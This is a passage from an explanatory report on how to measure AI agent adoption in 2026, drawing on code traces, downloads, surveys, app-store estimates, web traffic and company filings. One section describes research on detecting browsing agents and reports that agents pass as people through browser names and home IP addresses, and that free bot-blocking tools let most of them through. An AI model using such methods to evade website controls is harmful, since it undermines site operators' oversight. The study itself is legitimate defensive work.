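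False matches are a smaller problem for projects than for commits. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, 92% of the configuration files were genuine. Of the signatures in commit messages, 75% were genuine in the data to autumn 2025 and 90.5% in the data to spring 2026. Some false matches on author names came from people called Claude.

The samples also leave out most code. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counts 630 million projects on the site, and about 130,000 of them, or 0.02%, met Robbes's team's criteria for established projects. The samples include none of companies' private code. The team suspects that agent use is higher in private code because employers pay for it, but public code can't confirm that, and surveys of developers are a better source of evidence.

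### When a default setting changes

A default setting can distort these counts. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git*, the March 2026 version of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, introduced a setting that names Copilot as co-author of a commit. The setting was off by default until Microsoft switched it on in April. Developers then found the co-author line even in commits they had made with Copilot disabled, and Microsoft reversed the change.

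The new default, "all", also covered inline completions, in which Copilot only finishes code the developer is typing. heise's *WTF* reported this but found a narrower default in its own test, covering only chat and agents.

Suppose Copilot's chat and agents help with 100,000 commits a week and its inline completions help with another 300,000. If the setting is off by default and developers behind 5% of these commits switch it to "all", 20,000 commits name Copilot. If "all" is the default and developers behind 90% of the commits keep it, 360,000 do. Changing the default would therefore raise the count 18-fold, even if developers used Copilot exactly as before. If the default covered only chat and agents, and the same 90% kept it, the count would be 90,000.

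When a count jumps, a forecaster should check the tool's release notes for a changed setting and look at a trace that the setting doesn't affect. A real surge in the use of Copilot's agent should also show up in its branch names.

### Projects, commits and merged work

The invented weather library counts as an adopting project, although agents helped with only 18% of its commits. In Robbes and colleagues' April data, the median share of commits made with agents' help was about 10% in established projects with agent commits and 30% in new ones. Agents' share of added code may be higher, because in the established projects the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines and the median human commit added 10. If the library's commits were these sizes, the 18% made with agents' help would contain 40% of the added lines.

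Khosravani and Mockus found that agents' share of commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. But they measured this only within the 315,426 projects that had at least one agent commit between December and April, so the share across all projects must be lower. Selecting projects this way also accounts for some of the increase, because a project that first used an agent in March contributes only human commits to December's figure.

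Those 315,426 projects are less than 0.2% of the archive, compared with 26% of the established projects in Robbes and colleagues' sample. The figures are compatible because Robbes and colleagues filtered out dormant, tiny and copied projects, which probably make up most of the archive's 180 million repositories. The share of projects that use agents therefore means very little unless the filter is reported with it.

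Merged pull requests are closer to a measure of completed tasks, since a maintainer accepted the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) covers pull requests merged in 2025 in projects with at least 500 stars. It found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's over the same period. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. Most merged agent work therefore needed no visible repair in the first month, but counting merges slightly overstates agents' completed work relative to people's. Only 130 of the 6,774 agent pull requests came from Claude Code, so the study provides little evidence about Claude Code, the agent that leaves the most traces in 2026.

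The type of trace also affects what kind of work agents appear to do. Khosravani and Mockus checked this with Devin, an agent that leaves traces in both pull requests and commits. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

### The latest counts

Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* tracks the marks that coding agents leave on public GitHub every day. For the week to 25 October 2026, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) reports about 1.6 million marked pull requests for Claude Code, 334,000 for Codex, 128,000 for Cursor, 27,000 for Google's Jules, 13,000 for Copilot's agent and 8,700 for Devin. The counts for Jules, Copilot's agent and Devin are exact because these agents work through their own accounts, while the other figures are estimates.

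Estimates of the total number of marked commits and pull requests are rough. Amplifying (2026) put the total at 136.1 million on 28 August, and Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) put it at 214.1 million on 2 November. By 1 December, Amplifying (2026) estimated 225.8 million, 83% of it from Claude Code. Taken literally, these totals mean that agents added 1.2 million marks a day in September and October but only 0.4 million a day in November. But Amplifying warns that its large estimates can vary by 30 to 40% between runs. A 30% difference in Claude Code's count is about 56 million, nearly five times the total's increase in November.

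The samples of recent pull requests are more useful. In late August, 21% of 600 pull requests had a visible agent mark. The share was 32.5% in late September, 21% of 1,805 in early November and 17.8% of 1,990 on 1 December. Random error on the December figure is about 1.7 points either way, but the sample takes the most recent pull requests, so the time of day or one busy project could shift the figure by more than that. About a fifth of public pull requests had a visible agent mark in autumn 2026, with no clear trend.

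The six agents' weekly counts add up to about 9 million pull requests a month, and GitHub reported an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month in 2025. Dividing the first number by the second gives 21%, which is right only by coincidence, because the first number includes pull requests that nobody merged and the second is a year out of date.

GitHub has become much busier since then. Claw Times (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying that the site handles 275 million commits a week, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. It also relays a report that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in March 2026, up from about 4 million in September 2025. That is nearly twice Amplifying's monthly rate for October. If the figure is right and came from GitHub's own records, it may include private repositories and agents that Amplifying can't identify.

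Commits are a poor measure of this growth because agents make them at different intervals. Replit's agent commits after every prompt, while another agent might commit after an hour's work.

### Downloads and installs

Many coding agents are available through npm, a public library of software packages that publishes download counts. Amplifying (2026) lists 14.2 million raw npm downloads a week for Claude Code. This isn't a count of users, because each update can add another download for the same user, and companies' automated builds may install the package again every time they run.

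If every user downloaded five updates a week and there were no automated builds, 14.2 million weekly downloads would mean 2.84 million users. But one million users would produce the same total if 20,000 automated systems also each installed the package 460 times a week. A developer who released updates twice as often could nearly double the downloads without gaining any users.

The npm download count also misses people who install Claude Code directly, as Anthropic prefers, so downloads could fall while use grows. A forecaster can at least look for a weekend dip in downloads, which would suggest that some come from people, since people tend to work less at weekends while scheduled builds run as usual.

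Editor extension installs are an even weaker signal. The counts are usually cumulative, so they include everyone who tried an extension only once, and they may count someone with two computers twice. They also miss agents such as Cursor, which is itself an editor and needs no extension.

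## Surveys of developers and firms

Download counts and code traces provide little information about how many people use agents, so it makes sense to ask people directly, but the answers vary a lot. In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 50% of its respondents used AI agents at work at least weekly. JetBrains, which makes programming software, put the share at 90% for May to July.

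### Why two developer surveys disagree

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a short survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Of those who answered the question "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", 59% used agents (37% daily, 13% weekly and 9% monthly or less). JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 professional developers, of whom 68% used coding agents at work daily and 90% at least weekly.

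Timing could explain part of the gap, since agents spread quickly in 2026. In JetBrains' surveys, the share of developers using Claude Code at work was 18% in January and 39% in May–July. Occupation explains very little of the gap. Stack Overflow's respondents included students, executives and academics, but even among its full-stack developers, only 51% used agents at least weekly.

Question wording probably matters more. Stack Overflow let respondents say they used only AI technology "that is not autonomous", and 16% chose this answer. JetBrains counted the use of agents "in one form or another", so it might have classed some of those respondents as agent users.

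But another 21% of Stack Overflow's respondents used no AI at all, so they would have said no to any question about agents. In JetBrains' survey, only about 4% of employed developers used no AI tool at work, according to *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a brief on the Chinese news site DoNews. That difference accounts for about 17 of the 40 points, and it comes from who answered rather than how the questions were worded.

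Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), and it probably found the April respondents in much the same way. Developers who now take their questions to an agent have less reason to visit the site, so they are less likely to see the invitation. JetBrains instead recruited for its January survey mostly through Instagram ads and, in China, the website Zhihu, according to its *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026).

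JetBrains' 90% is probably closer to the truth for professional developers than Stack Overflow's 50%. JetBrains limited its sample to people who write code professionally, set quotas by region and weighted the answers. But it sells coding agents, so it benefits from a high figure.

### When the question changes between editions

Stack Overflow's annual survey is much larger. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) announced its opening on 23 June, and it ran for seven weeks. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports 30,903 responses from 169 countries, though only about 14,400 people answered the question on attitudes to AI.

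In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users use coding agents, and 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Neither figure is a share of all developers. If 79% of developers use AI, as in the April survey, then 52% of all developers use coding agents. If 96% use AI, as in JetBrains' survey, the share is 63%.

Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey is also hard to compare with earlier editions. From 2023 to 2025, Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026, Our World in Data notes, it asked about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" and had people tick each type they used. It also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so Our World in Data switched to counting people who create code as a primary part of their job. A difference between the 2025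 and 2026 results could come from any of these changes.

New answer options can have an even larger effect. Stack Overflow reports that the share of respondents with some trust in AI's output rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. The 2025 survey used a plain scale from trust to distrust. In 2026 the most popular answer, with 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which even a sceptic who checks every line could choose. Much of the rise therefore probably comes from the new options.

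The rise in agent use from 31% in the 2025 annual survey to 59% in April 2026 is more reliable, because Stack Overflow compared answers to the same question. But the share of respondents using no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. The April sample probably just included more non-users, since it seems unlikely that so many developers gave up AI that year. Among respondents who used AI, agent use rose from 36% (31 ÷ 86) to 75% (59 ÷ 79). If non-users had made up 14% of the April sample, as in 2025, overall agent use would have been about 64%, so the published comparison may understate the growth.

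### Asking firms

In a survey of firms, one person usually answers for the whole organisation. In McKinsey's mid-2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs had only begun to experiment with agents. For a forecaster estimating regular use, the 23% is a better starting point than the combined 62%.

| Survey | Who answered | Recruitment | What counted as use | Result |
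|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, late April 2026 | 1,100 developers and other professionals | Volunteers | Using agents at work, however rarely | 59% |
| Stack Overflow, June to August 2026 | More than 30,000 people, with fewer answering on AI | Volunteers, mainly from its site, blog and email list | Using coding agents, among people who use AI | 66% |
| JetBrains, May to July 2026 | More than 15,000 professional developers | Volunteers, with regional quotas and weighting | Using coding agents at work at least weekly | 90% |
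| McKinsey, mid-2025 | About 2,000 people answering for their organisations | Online survey | Organisation at least experimenting with agents | 62% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | More than 500 US technical leaders | With a research firm, Material | Organisation using agents for multi-stage workflows | 57% |

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, by contrast, picks businesses at random from official records. Its regular question is about the use of AI in general over the past two weeks, so the results aren't comparable with figures for agents. When the bureau introduced this question in 2023, the wording covered only AI used in producing goods or services, so a bakery that used AI only to write its adverts could truthfully answer no.

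An invented example shows how far wording alone can move a figure. Suppose 100 firms fall into four groups:

| Firms | Situation | Ever used an agent? | Used one in the past week? | Have one in production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Never tried an agent | No | No | No |
| 50 | Tried one, but not in the past week | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | Running a pilot this week | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | Rely on an agent for daily business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
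| | **Adoption rate** | **80%** | **30%** | **10%** |

All three rates are correct. But if one company publishes the 10% rate this year and another publishes an 80% rate next year, a careless reader will conclude that adoption grew eightfold, even if no firm has changed what it does.

The rate also depends on whether the analyst counts firms equally or weights them by employment. Suppose the ten firms with an agent in production have 1,000 employees each and the other 90 have 20 each. The ten firms then employ 10,000 of the 11,800 workers, so the adoption rate for agents in production is 10% when firms count equally and 85% when weighted by employment. If only one in twenty employees at those ten firms uses the agent, the users are 500 people, or 4% of all workers. News reports could describe any of these three figures as the share of "business" using agents.

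### Sampling error and volunteers

A survey that picks people at random will still miss the true share by a little, through luck. The usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people who responded. About 95% of random samples will land within this distance of the truth.

For the 59% in Stack Overflow's April survey, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 1,100) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. For JetBrains' 90%, it is about half a point, though weighting would make it somewhat larger. Sampling error therefore can't explain the 40-point gap between the two surveys on weekly use.

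The formula covers only random sampling error, and both surveys relied on volunteers. Suppose there are a million developers and 60% of them use agents weekly. A company invites all of them to a survey, and 2% of the agent users respond but only 1% of the others, who find the topic less interesting. The company gets 12,000 responses from agent users and 4,000 from everyone else, so it reports that 75% of developers use agents. The formula gives a margin of error of 0.7 points, but the estimate is 15 points too high.

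Doubling both response rates would shrink the margin of error to 0.5 points, but the estimate would still be 75%. If a random sample of 400 developers all responded, the margin of error would be nearly 5 points, but the estimate would probably fall between 55% and 65%.

Companies can reduce this problem. JetBrains left AI out of the promotion for its January survey to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics, and it kept its own name off the ads. Only about 16% of responses came from its existing research panel. It weighted answers to the 2026 Developer Ecosystem Survey, the source of the 90% figure, by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products.

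Weighting can only correct for traits that the company asks about and whose true distribution it can estimate. If agent users were more likely to respond in every region and every programming language, the weighted estimate of agent use would still be too high. JetBrains similarly warned in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that some bias could remain after weighting because its own customers may have been more likely to respond.

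Surveys that advertise AI as their subject are at greater risk of self-selection bias. The State of Web Dev AI survey collected data from 7,258 developers, and its organisers warn that people who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill it in (relayed in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, 2026).

### An academic survey and a vendor's survey

Pan and colleagues, most of them at American universities, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and ran a 47-question online survey of agent developers from late July to late October 2025. They promoted the survey through agent-focused conferences, online courses and social networks. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. All the questions were optional, so many results rest on fewer answers.

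Sixty people answered the question about how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. They reported that 68% of agents run for at most ten steps and 47% for fewer than five. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

In interviews, the teams said that they limited their agents on purpose to keep them reliable, which helps explain these low numbers. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each part on its own but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict checks.

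The results count each agent once, however many people use it, so they describe systems rather than use. About 43% of the deployed agents had hundreds of users, while 26% had between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. A few popular agents that work very differently from the rest could account for most of the activity. Pan and colleagues also began recruiting for the interviews among their professional contacts, and they present the study as a record of leading practice and don't claim that it covers all agents.

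Their data are now more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. But in Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, so close supervision was still common then.

A late 2025 survey by Anthropic and the research firm Material suggests more extensive use of agents. It asked engineering leaders, IT executives and other technical decision-makers at US organisations. It found that 57% used agents for multi-stage workflows, 86% used coding agents for production code, and 42% trusted them to lead development work with human oversight. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, because a company with one agent that takes four steps and then waits for approval can truthfully report a multi-stage workflow.

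Anthropic's interest may still have shaped the results. An executive who approved buying an agent has a reason to call it a success, and people keen on agents are probably more willing to take a survey about them. A vendor also chooses what to ask. Anthropic's findings cover returns, plans and obstacles, but not how many organisations tried an agent and gave up on it. It published them alongside stories about successful customers.

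The answers also suggest that respondents had a loose idea of what an agent is. If 80% of organisations saw returns from agents but only 57% used agents for multi-stage workflows, at least 23% saw returns from something simpler. Many of these simpler systems wouldn't count as agents under a definition that requires several steps.

*State of Development 2026* (2026) surveyed 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and UK. Its publisher, Temporal, sells software for running long automated processes and says in introducing the results that it looked for "the engineers who've actually figured it out". Such a sample can help companies copy good practice, but it can't show how common that practice is.

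Comparisons within a vendor's survey are often more useful than its headline figure. Anthropic found that 91% of large enterprises used coding agents for production code, compared with 83% of small and mid-sized businesses. If enthusiasts are overrepresented to the same degree in both groups, both figures are too high, but usage is probably still higher among large enterprises.

### What surveys add to usage logs

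Surveys count people and firms, which token logs can't do. A developer who runs agents all night uses far more tokens than one who runs a single short task each week, but each counts as one person in a survey. Surveys also cover work that leaves no public trace, such as work in private code and commits that agents don't sign.

Surveys can also measure how heavily people rely on agents. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked the same developers what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents", written with some AI assistance or written without any. Agents wrote 47% on average, but about 22% of developers let agents write more than 80% of their code. So even if nine in ten developers use agents every week, most do a good part of the coding themselves.

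The 47% figure for agents is rough. Respondents picked ranges such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The three averages (47%, 38% and 27%) add up to 112%, and scaling them down to 100% would put the agents' share at about 42%. The figure also depends on respondents' memory, and few developers keep track of how each line was written.

Usage logs reveal little about non-use, because people who don't use agents generate no records. Card and invoice data can show that a firm pays for an agent, but not whether its staff have stopped using it. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 17% of respondents didn't use agents but planned to. By April 2026, only 4% were still planning to start, while 16% used only other kinds of AI and 21% used no AI. If the samples were comparable, most of the people who had been planning to use agents had started, which would leave fewer likely new users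 for the next year.

Logs are better than surveys for detecting the use of agents that people don't recognize as agents. An accountant who asks the assistant in her spreadsheet program to reconcile two accounts may set off a dozen tool calls. If she thinks of the assistant as a chatbot, she will say in a survey that she has never used an agent.

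## App store estimates and web traffic

People who use an agent to book travel or order groceries rarely leave traces on GitHub or OpenRouter, but many of them use a phone app. Apple and Google publish charts of the most popular apps but show download counts only to each app's own developer. Several firms sell estimates of these counts to everyone else.

### From chart ranks to downloads

Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* outlines a common method:

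1. The firm collects public data. Apptopia scans both stores every hour and records 35 kinds of data for each country, including rank, ratings and price.
2. It gets real figures from developers who agree to share them. More than 225,000 apps share theirs with Apptopia.
3. It builds models that relate the public data to the real figures.
4. It applies the models to all the other apps.

Appfigures works in much the same way, with data from "hundreds of thousands" of apps. Suppose three apps that share their data are at ranks 1, 4 and 25 in one day's chart, with 200,000, 100,000 and 40,000 downloads. The curve 200,000 ÷ √rank fits all three, so the estimate for an app at rank 16 with private figures would be 50,000 downloads. Real models are more complicated, but they still rely on the assumption that apps with private figures behave like apps that share theirs.

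An app's rank only compares it with its rivals at the time, so the same rank takes more downloads in a busier week. Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the US on 8 September 2026. Within days it ranked second in the US App Store with only about 83,000 iOS downloads in total, according to *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026).

Store charts don't show whether people open an app after downloading it, so firms estimate usage from panels of people whose phones report which apps they open. If 50 members of a 100,000-person panel open an agent one day, and the country has 300 million phone users, the estimate is 150,000 daily users. Because the estimate is based on only 50 people, chance alone could put it off by about 28% in either direction. Panel members may also differ from other phone users.

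The firms admit to some error but seldom quantify it. AppTweak concedes that no outside firm can be perfectly accurate, and Appfigures stresses its accuracy without giving a margin of error. *Rankings & Market Intelligence*, by MWM, which also sells estimates, reports that providers differ by 20 to 50% on the same app's revenue. MWM recommends using revenue estimates for trends instead of absolute amounts, which is sensible as long as the method stays the same. But Appfigures has made more than 100 major updates to its models. If an old model's estimates are 20% too low and its replacement's are 20% too high, an app with steady downloads will appear to grow by 50%.

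Analysts can also easily look up the wrong app. Similarweb, which ranks apps by current installs and active users over 28 days, lists an app called Muse at number 711 in the US Health & Fitness category, but it belongs to a maker of wearable devices, not to Meta. Renamed apps cause a similar problem. Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* reports that Meta launched its Meta AI app in 2025 by renaming an existing app for setting up smart glasses, which already had 2.5 million downloads. A cumulative count for Meta AI would include those earlier downloads.

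### Counting Muse's users

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (Global News, *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, 2026). He also said that a quarter of adopters used it daily (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Hutchinson had reported more than 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users (*Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, 2026).

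Newer estimates come from the research firm Sensor Tower and the bank Morgan Stanley, relayed in 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Together these sources cover most of the usual measures:

| Measure | What adds one to the count | Figure for Muse in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A person online in a country that has Muse | Over 700 million, early December (Morgan Stanley) |
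| Download | A copy fetched from an app store | About 510,000 a day, 30 days to early December (Sensor Tower) |
| Install | A device that has the app now | – |
| Account | A person who sets up an agent | Over 10 million in the US and Canada, 21 October (Meta) |
| Monthly active user | A person who uses it at least once in a month | – |
| Weekly active user | A person who uses it at least once in a week | 3 million, about 1 October |
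| Daily active user | A person who uses it that day | About 2.5 million, October (a quarter of Meta's 10 million) |

Sensor Tower's estimates make Meta's count believable. It estimated an average of 260,000 downloads a day over the first 30 days, or 7.8 million in total, and the same pace until 21 October would give about 11.4 million. The comparison is rough because some people download an app and never set up an account, while others download it on two devices. Sensor Tower also estimated that 23% of early users came back 14 days after installing Muse, close to Meta's figure of a quarter using it daily.

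Morgan Stanley based its estimate of 700 million on the population and internet access of the eight countries where Muse is available, so the figure includes people who have never heard of Muse. 金融界's headline calls all 700 million "users".

According to the same headline, daily downloads nearly doubled, from 260,000 in the first 30 days to 510,000 in the latest 30. But about 70% of the recent downloads came from outside the US, which leaves roughly 153,000 a day in the US. Most downloads in the first month were presumably American, so US downloads have probably fallen and the growth has come from new countries.

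Retention has improved too. By 4 December, 37% of users were coming back after 14 days and 45% after seven, about the same as for Facebook. The change in countries may also explain part of that improvement, if users in the newer markets return more often.

### Agent use that app figures miss

Muse has its own app, but OpenAI offers its personal agents, called Dots, as part of a ChatGPT subscription, and ChatGPT's app figures mostly reflect chat. Sensor Tower estimated that the app had 1 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If 10 million of those people started using agents, the total wouldn't change.

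Dots launched in September for subscribers to OpenAI's expensive Pro plan only. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was because it needed a lot of computing power. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and gave Plus and Pro users a redesigned mobile app, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). If people opened the app more that week, either change could be the reason.

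There seems to be no public count of Dots users. The nearest figure is OpenAI's count of paying ChatGPT users. *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026), a Korean news article, reports OpenAI as saying that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT on individual and business plans. That is at best an upper limit on how many people could use Dots, and it doesn't show how many have tried it.

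Revenue estimates for apps are an even weaker measure of use. They miss subscriptions bought on OpenAI's website, because those payments don't go through Apple's or Google's store. Muse is free unless the user wants more tokens or a more advanced model, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. People could therefore use Muse heavily while its estimated store revenue stayed close to zero.

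An agent can also work while its app is closed. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If someone opens the app on Monday and asks Muse to watch flight prices all week, the app records one day of use for seven days of work. Dots connects to Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Capelouto's *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (2026), so an office worker could give it jobs all day without opening ChatGPT.

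Assistants that come preinstalled on phones don't add to download counts, but install counts include everyone who owns the phone, even people who have never used the assistant.

### How websites recognise agents

When an agent shops or books a flight, it usually has to visit a website. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver and protect websites for other companies, see much of this traffic, but they have to work out which visitors are agents.

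The simplest clue to what is visiting a website is the "user agent", a line of text in which every browser or bot identifies its software. The term is much older than AI agents. OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects pages to train models, gives its own name there. But any software can send any name, and many browsing agents work through an ordinary browser and send that browser's name. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, its requests also come from the user's home connection, as Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent*. A website that checks only the name and IP address will count such an agent as a person.

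Signed requests are harder to fake. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signature. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced the first four participants: ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list several agents that don't do it, including Perplexity's Comet. A count of signed requests therefore gives only a minimum for agent traffic, and it rises whenever another operator starts signing.

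Websites can also study how a visitor behaves. Wang and colleagues tested this with seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Comet, on a website they built. Each agent made about 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post on a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The site recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements, along with technical details of each browser, such as screen size and fonts. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

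When the classifier used browser details alone, it often confused one agent with another, because several agents had identical details. From behaviour, it identified almost every visitor correctly. The agents pasted text or typed it far faster and more evenly than people, and their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. On a kind of task missing from its training data, the classifier was much less accurate with behaviour alone, but adding browser details restored most of its accuracy.

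Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare's paid tools may do better, but a traffic count that relied on the free ones would probably have missed most of these agents.

### People counted as agents

The classifier's near-perfect scores may not hold up on the open web. It only had to choose between seven known agents and a group of students from one university, and agents were the large majority of its visitors. On most websites they are probably a small minority, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. If agents make up a share *a* of visits, and a detector catches a share *d* of them but wrongly flags a share *f* of people, then

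measured share = *d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the true share of agents (*a*) is 1%, 95% of agents are correctly identified (*d*), and 2% of people are misidentified as agents (*f*). The measured share is then 2.93%, and about two thirds of the "agents" are people. If the true share doubles to 2%, the measured share rises to 3.86%, an increase of only about a third.

Akamai found that the people its model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. A restaurant's website, where many people only check the opening hours, might therefore appear to get more agent traffic than an online shop where people browse.

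Some visits involve both a person and an agent. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that behaviour on websites using Precursor, a Cloudflare detection system, often shifts from human to agentic and back within a session. If a shopper looks at 20 pages and then has an agent handle a five-page checkout, the agent accounts for 20% of the page views and completes the only purchase. A website that gives each session a single label would count the whole visit as either human or agentic.

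### Crawlers and agents in traffic figures

Most published figures are for AI bots in general. Wang and colleagues divide these bots into four kinds:

- Training crawlers collect pages to train models.
- Search crawlers build an index for AI search.
- Assistant crawlers fetch a page when a chatbot needs it to answer a question.
- Browsing agents carry out tasks on websites.

A browsing agent fetches pages for a user, but a training crawler such as GPTBot fetches them for the company that runs it, so crawlers can generate enormous traffic without any users. A crawler that fetches a million pages adds as much traffic as 50,000 agents that each view 20 pages.

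Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of HTML traffic (roughly, requests for web pages) in 2025. This is a rough upper limit on the share from agents that Cloudflare could recognise at the time, and it excludes agents that passed for people.

There seems to be no comparable public figure for browsing agents alone in 2026. Lee and Elmore report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites), or about 2,800 per zone. Precursor evaluates people as well as agents, so the total shows how widely Cloudflare's customers use it, not how many agents visited.

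Purchases are a closer measure of completed tasks than visits are. 송 puts AI's share of Black Friday payments at under 1%. That figure presumably excludes purchases where an agent found the product and a person paid.

Web traffic may become a less useful measure of agent use if agents stop using websites. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a business's agent. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents eventually to stop navigating "every digital experience like a human". Agents could then make more purchases while visiting ordinary web pages less often.

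### Checking a headline about agent traffic

If a headline announces that "agent traffic rose tenfold", a forecaster should check four things:

1. What is the base? A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of visits is tenfold, but 99.9% of visits still come from elsewhere. It also matters what the percentage is a share of. Wang and colleagues give 38.7% in one place as the share of the top million websites that received AI bot traffic in 2024, and in another as AI bots' share of all web traffic that year. The first version is almost certainly right, since the second would mean that their share of traffic fell from 38.7% to about 8.7% in a year.
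2. What counts as an agent? If the figure includes crawlers, one company collecting training data could cause most of the rise. If it includes assistant crawlers, some of the "agents" are chatbots looking up a fact.
3. Which websites are in the sample? Shops probably attract more agents than local newspapers do, and websites that pay for bot detection may do so because they already get many bots. The total will also rise if more websites join.
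4. Did the method change? A new detector, a longer list of known names or wider use of signatures can reveal agents that were there all along.

Several changes can raise a count of agent web traffic without any new users, and their effects multiply. Suppose a count covers only signed requests. If the number of similar websites in the sample doubles and the share of agents that sign rises from 20% to 50%, the count would grow fivefold with no change in agent use. If agents also opened twice as many pages per task, it would grow tenfold.

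## Company accounts, earnings calls and business spending

AI companies can measure directly how much people use their agents, and publicly traded ones have to publish some of what they know. Their accounts also cover use that doesn't go through OpenRouter or show up on GitHub. But companies write these accounts for investors, who mostly want to know about money and customers, so the figures rarely separate agents from other AI products.

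### How far a statement binds the speaker

A company is most accountable for what it says in securities filings. In the US, investors can sue over a false statement in the document that registers shares for sale, so lawyers and accountants check it closely. But the regulator doesn't vouch for the numbers, as the cover of Anthropic's *S-1/A-1* states. Audited annual figures in a filing are more reliable than unaudited quarterly ones.

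Prepared remarks on earnings calls are the next most reliable source. Fraud law covers them too, but the company picks which figures to give and often doesn't define them. Executives' answers to questions and posts on social media are checked less. Nobody is legally accountable for the accuracy of figures leaked to the press, and the person leaking them may have an old draft or a reason to pick a flattering number.

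Leaks can still be accurate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that press reports in mid-October 2026 put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and the figure in the November filing was less than 1% higher. The leaked profit margin was further off. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an adjusted operating margin of 11% from Bloomberg, while Anthropic later reported 15%. The two figures may use different definitions, which is hard to check with a leak.

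A close reading of a filing can be as informative as a leak. Anthropic included no third-quarter accounts in the October version of its filing, but described the quarter's revenue as 86 times that of late 2024. In *Anthropic, First Read*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used this ratio to estimate the quarter's revenue at about $16.9 billion, a week before Anthropic published the exact number.

This ranking is based only on accuracy. An executive's post about weekly Codex users can be more useful for estimating agent use than an audited figure for total revenue.

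### What the usual measures count

| Measure | What it records | How it can rise without more agent work |
|---|---|---|
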